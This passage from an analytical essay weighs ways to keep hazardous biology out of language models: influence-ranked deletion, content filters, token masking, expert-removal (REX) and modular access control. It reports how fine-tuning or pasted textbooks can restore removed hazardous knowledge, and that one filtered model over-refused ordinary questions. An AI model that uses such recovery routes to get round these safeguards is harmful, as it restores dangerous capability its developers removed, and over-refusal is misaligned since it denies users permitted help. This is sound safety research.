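Some of the "non-viral" relatives may also be mislabeled. Animal genomes contain the remains of ancient viruses, and a database that sorts proteins by organism can list effectively viral proteins as animal ones. The comparison doesn't separate these from truly non-viral proteins, so it may overstate what benign data contributes. The same error would occur in a language model experiment if a microbiology chapter containing a hazardous case study were labeled benign.

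Even a flawless result from protein models would be uncertain evidence about textbooks. A related protein helps because its sequence resembles the target's, so it is more like a paraphrase than an introductory chapter. No entry in a protein database explains a principle or defines a term that the model needs to understand another entry. The protein models also can't use a specialist paper supplied in the prompt. The tests measure how well the models predict viral proteins, which is neither a hazardous capability nor the ability to answer questions about one.

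The value of related data seems likely to depend on the task and the size of the model here too. A model might need little introductory biology for a hazard benchmark that tests isolated facts, but much more for a task that requires reasoning from principles.

### The experiment that these studies leave out

None of the five studies removed introductory science while keeping the hazardous text, or did the equivalent with a stand-in. Nor did any retrain a model without textbooks that had ranked highly for influence.

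| Study | Target text removed | Target and related text removed | Only related text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Yes | Partly, with the term list alone | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Partly, at strict thresholds | No |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Yes | Partly, with the widest filters | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Yes | Partly, with a cut of 20% | No |
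| Maiwald and colleagues | Yes, in tier 1 | Yes, in tier 0 | No |

The missing arm, which would remove only the introductory text, matters because the other arms can't show whether the skill depends on the basics. In the worked example, the hazard score is 60 with all the data and 32 without the hazardous text. A filtering study would produce those same two scores whether removing all the introductory text alone would leave the score at 60 or lower it to 45. The skill doesn't depend on the basics if the score stays at 60, but it clearly does if the score falls to 45.

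Even the protein study, which removed both kinds of data, can't settle this. Its 0.0855 nats measure how much the relatives help a model trained without viral proteins. With viral proteins in the data, the relatives might help less, because the model can learn the same patterns directly from the viral proteins. They might also help more, if they make it easier for the model to learn from the viral proteins. Testing this would require training a model on the full data without the relatives. Dai and colleagues ran this kind of test for grammar, and removing the indirect evidence hurt performance even though direct evidence remained.

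This gap in the evidence matters most when filtering is imperfect, as it is for every developer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* deliberately gave its filter some wrong labels and found that even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A filtered corpus is therefore likely to contain a little hazardous text and a lot of ordinary biology. If basic knowledge helps a model learn more from each hazardous document, it should help most in a corpus like this. No study has varied the amount of basic science while leaving the same few hazardous documents in place, so nobody knows whether this effect exists or how large it is.

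## What each answer implies for deleting the text

A developer who has to finalize a training corpus next month can't wait for the missing experiment. They have to decide what to do with the microbiology chapter based on their own checks and retraining tests, and simply deleting it is the best response to only a few of the possible findings.

| Finding | What deleting the text would do | Better course |
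|---|---|---|
| Scoring artifact | Nothing for safety, at some cost in useful knowledge | Keep the text and repair the ranking |
| Query artifact | Lower the benchmark score but not the hazardous skill | Keep the text and change the questions |
| Real support that other texts can replace | Almost nothing | Decide about the whole subject |
| Real support specific to these texts | Lower the hazard at a cost the developer can measure | Delete or replace them if the trade is good |
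| Hazardous passage in a benign text | Lower the hazard but lose the harmless remainder | Remove the passage |
| Undecided | Unknown | Compare the costs of the two possible mistakes |

### Deletions that buy no safety

If the chapter's rank is a scoring artifact, deleting it removes a useful text and wastes a place in the forget set. Suppose the developer can delete only 10,000 documents and chooses the 10,000 with the highest scores. If 4,000 of them rank there only because of large gradients or a quiz layout, up to 4,000 hazardous documents just below the cut-off stay in the corpus. Taking the chapter off the list by hand doesn't solve this, because the same fault has probably raised the scores of thousands of other texts that nobody will check. The developer should correct the scoring method and rescore every document.

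Deleting the text because of a query artifact can do more harm, since it changes the evidence the developer relies on. Suppose a company adds extra safeguards to any model that scores above 50 on its hazard test. In the earlier invented example, removing all introductory text lowers the score from 60 to 45, so the company would not add them. But if the lost points all came from questions a first-year student could answer, the model may be as useful to an attacker as before, with fewer safeguards and worse knowledge of biology. The developer should remove the questions that need only general science, then rank the documents again and reset the threshold for the new test.

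### One chapter or a whole subject

If a chapter does support the hazardous capability but other texts could replace it, keeping or deleting it has almost no effect on either the hazard or the model's knowledge of biology. The developer's more important decision is whether to remove all introductory microbiology.

If the ranked texts specifically support the hazardous capability, removing them would lower the hazard score clearly more than removing the matched control texts. In that case deletion can work, and the drop in the general science score shows how much ordinary science the model loses. Replacing the ranked texts may reduce that loss. If the matched texts teach the same ordinary biology but contribute less to the hazard score, the developer can substitute more texts like them and lose little science.

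A hazardous passage in a benign chapter, such as a boxed case study, is the easiest case. The developer deletes the passage, searches the corpus for other copies of it, and keeps the rest of the chapter.

### Why "prerequisite" does not mean "delete"

If a hazardous skill needs basic biology, removing basic biology text would probably prevent the skill, but the developer also has to consider what else the model would lose. Suppose that, in the invented retraining example, removing all introductory text lowers the general science score by 20 points and removing the hazardous text lowers it by 1 point.

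| What the developer removes | Hazard points lost | Science points lost | Hazard points lost per science point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All introductory text | 15 | 20 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Hazardous text | 28 | 1 | 28/1 = 28 |
| Introductory text, once the hazardous text is gone | 2 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.1 |

Removing the hazardous text is about 37 times as efficient as removing the introductory text, but the exact ratio isn't reliable because it divides by a very small science loss. With three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 1 point, a measured science loss of 1 point could really be 2.6. That would lower the rate for hazardous text from 28 to about 11, which is still far better than the 0.75 for introductory text.

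The third row assumes the introductory text is worth the same 20 science points either way. It describes the choice most developers would face, since few would remove introductory text and leave the hazardous documents in place. Once the hazardous documents are gone, removing the introductory text as well gains very little. A real filter misses some hazardous documents, which would put the rate between 0.1 and 0.75.

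Basic texts are also public, so anyone can supply them again. A user can paste a chapter into the prompt or let the model search the web, and someone with the model's weights can fine-tune it on many textbooks. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a specialist abstract in the prompt. However, if the model needed the basic texts to learn from specialist papers during pretraining, restoring those texts might not restore the skill. An attacker would then have to supply the papers too.

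### When removing a whole subject may be justified

The exchange rate leaves out how bad the hazard is. Let $w$ be the number of science points that the developer would give up to lower the hazard score by one point. Removing introductory text on top of hazardous text is worthwhile if $2w > 20$, or $w > 10$. A developer worried about a skill that could help someone kill millions of people might well set $w$ above 10. (They should first make sure that the points mean something. A fall from 32 to 30 on a test where guessing gives 25 may not change what anyone can do.)

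Losing the science may also matter little to a model's users. A model that only writes database code or routes customer complaints can lose all its microbiology without anyone noticing. Its developer has good reason to remove the whole subject. Doing so also addresses substitution and catches many hazardous documents that a narrower filter would miss.

This argument is weaker for a general assistant, whose users include biology students, nurses and people trying to understand a diagnosis. Many of them need the introductory material. The same knowledge can also help people defend against the hazard, for example by developing vaccines.

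### When the tests leave the matter open

Often the developer won't know whether a fall in the hazard score reflects a prerequisite or a query artifact. Deleting the text will almost certainly remove useful knowledge and may not improve safety, but keeping it leaves a hazard in place if the hazardous skill depends on it. If there is a 20% chance that the 15-point fall reflects the hazardous skill, removing all introductory text has an expected benefit of 3 points and again lowers the science score by 20 points.

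The right amount of caution also depends on how easily the developer can correct each mistake. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if later tests look bad. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall them, so the same doubt justifies more caution. For a single chapter, neither mistake does much harm, so the developer may as well keep the chapter and spend the retraining budget on the subject as a whole.

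### Masking the passage instead of deleting the document

Deleting a whole document also discards harmless text when only part of it is hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares two ways to filter individual tokens instead. Loss masking lets the model read the unwanted tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. This keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about those tokens from their context. Removal replaces the tokens with a placeholder, which prevents that learning but leaves gaps in the text.

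Removal spared more biology than document deletion did, and it was also harder to undo. The largest model trained this way needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning text to recover its medical knowledge as a model treated with a standard unlearning method. After document deletion, the figure was only 1.5 times.

Deleting documents also interfered with refusal training. The researchers tried to teach each model to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with document deletion refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. So a developer who deletes whole documents may find it harder to add a good refusal policy afterwards.

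The hard part of deleting the text is finding the right tokens. On web text, the researchers' token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.941 for the document classifier. Masking one boxed case study in a microbiology chapter should be easy once a person has found it, but masking is harder when a sentence mixes ordinary explanation with hazardous detail.

### Moving the knowledge into removable parts

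Developers can also leave the text in the corpus and control which parts of the model it affects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends every token to a few of them.

REX starts from a finished model and adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that activate more on hazardous text than on general text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and the router, and general text passes only through the original experts. The developer then removes the new experts and applies light unlearning to what remains. Keeping the new experts instead gives a full model for authorised users.

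The table shows accuracy in percent before and after REX on the WMDP biology questions, on the ten biology and health subjects of MMLU, and on its other subjects:

| Model | Hazard questions | Biology and health | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 → 29.6 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 → 33.6 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |

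All three models lost 20 points or more in biology and health. They lost 2.1 to 2.6 hazard points for each science point lost, which is better than removing all introductory text in the invented example but much worse than removing only hazardous text. Jin and colleagues report that Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score changes by less than 3 points, but that compares the model with and without the new experts. The score falls by 5.2 points relative to the original model.

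Removing the new experts lowered Intern-S2's score on the hazard questions to 64.3%, while removing the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%, so having fewer parts doesn't fully explain why the models' hazard scores fell. The rest of the drop came from the unlearning step.

On its own, the unlearning step lowered Intern-S2's hazard score to 33.3% and reduced its performance in biology and health by only 2.9 points. But fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed, brought the hazard score back to 81.0%. The method that spared biology was therefore also the one whose effect didn't last, which could mean that the hazardous knowledge rests on ordinary biology. It could equally mean that the new experts held both kinds of knowledge, since the hazardous training text consisted of research papers that also teach much ordinary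 biology.

REX held up better, but the result depended on the order of the steps. Fine-tuning the full Qwen3.5 model and then removing the new experts gave a hazard score of 42.8%, while removing the experts before fine-tuning gave 63.0%. Someone who downloads the public model never has the removed experts, so the second figure is probably the better guide to what could happen after release. Each of these training runs used a single seed.

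### Separate models for different users

Deleting text from the training data gives every user the same restricted model, though a vaccine laboratory and a member of the public have different needs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call separately trained models the gold standard, because it is hard to elicit knowledge from a model that never saw the relevant text. But five sets of permitted abilities would take five pretraining runs. It is cheaper to train one model on filtered data and then fine-tune a copy on the specialist text, but the developer still has to run several models, some of which may get little use.

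Roland and colleagues' own method, GRAM, approximates all five in one run. It adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on that subject always trains its module, but trains the shared part of the network only some of the time. Switching the module off later removes most of what the model learned about the subject. They tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with models of up to 5 billion parameters, and its results stayed close to those of data filtering throughout. However, they measured how well the models predict text, and their test of whether fine-tuning restores the removed abilities used only about half a million tokens. They expect that more fine-tuning would partly restore those abilities, even in models trained on filtered data.

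General text can teach a model a lot about a topic that has been filtered out. In one of the simpler experiments, small models were trained on children's stories with certain topics left out. The model trained without stories about deadlines did as well on them as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training, because most of what it takes to predict a story about a deadline is also in the other stories.

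Under such a scheme, the microbiology chapter would stay in the shared part and specialist virology papers would go into the module. The developer would not have to delete either, but would still have to decide which subjects belong in the shared part.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests a similar arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The paper found that most of filtering's effect comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material back without restarting training. Companies already offer specialist models to selected users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery, available worldwide since September to eligible organisations through a trusted-access programme. Such a model lowers the hazard only if the general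 model lacks the dangerous knowledge or has strong safeguards, and if the vetting works.

### Choosing documents by score or by content

For all these alternatives, someone must decide which text counts as hazardous. Developers have mostly done this by content, with term lists and classifiers. The microbiology chapter is a hard case because a good content classifier would keep it, while the influence ranking puts it near the top.

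The best argument for filtering by attribution scores is that a content filter misses influential text that looks harmless. Quirke and colleagues recommend the most exact attribution methods for ambitious filtering of biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy matters most. They also describe research in which filtering by attribution reduced broad misbehaviour as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers.

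Content methods are strong competitors, however. In Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, an LLM judge that read the examples easily beat EK-FAC. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses WildGuard as its baseline because, although the classifier labels all of the bad advice unsafe, its confidence carries a lot of information about which examples are unsafe. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate influence rankings with less compute, reports that influence methods consistently beat their baselines at filtering toxic text and tracing facts. But it also cites work in which comparing activations chose better training data at larger scales.

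Matlin and colleagues propose combining the two. Developers would use attribution to find which properties make text influential, then write a rule based on those properties that works on new text without influence scores. Their main example is the research on toxic language in which deleting whole documents worked badly. The researchers then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries, much as the contrast score does, and suppressed dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of all tokens. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. However, the study used fixed tokens from one corpus, so it doesn't show that a general rule would work on another corpus or beat a token classifier that needs little compute.

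Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they are specific about the test their proposal should face:

- The developer finds the rule on one corpus and tests it on another.
- The final questions differ in format from those used for attribution.
- Competing methods get the same total compute, including what attribution spent on finding the rule, and can use the savings on more training.
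- Each arm has at least three seeds, and the developer sets limits on damage to other abilities in advance.

Proponents of attribution-based rules accept that their position fails if, under these conditions, the rules don't beat simpler classifiers or filters based on how predictable a text is. Nobody has yet run this comparison for hazardous biology.

For now, content looks like a better basis for deletion than attribution scores, which are more useful for checking what the content filter missed. A ranking describes the texts that one model happened to learn from. If those texts are deleted, the next model can learn the same thing from substitutes, which a rule about content would also catch. A person should read any highly ranked document that the filter kept. If it contains a hazardous passage, the developer can improve the filter and rerun it on the whole corpus. If it is an ordinary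 microbiology chapter, its rank alone doesn't justify deleting it.

The ranking also needs protection, because a list of the documents that best teach a hazardous skill would help the people the developer is trying to stop. Matlin and colleagues warn that maps from abilities to their sources could help someone poison a model's training data or concentrate harmful skills.
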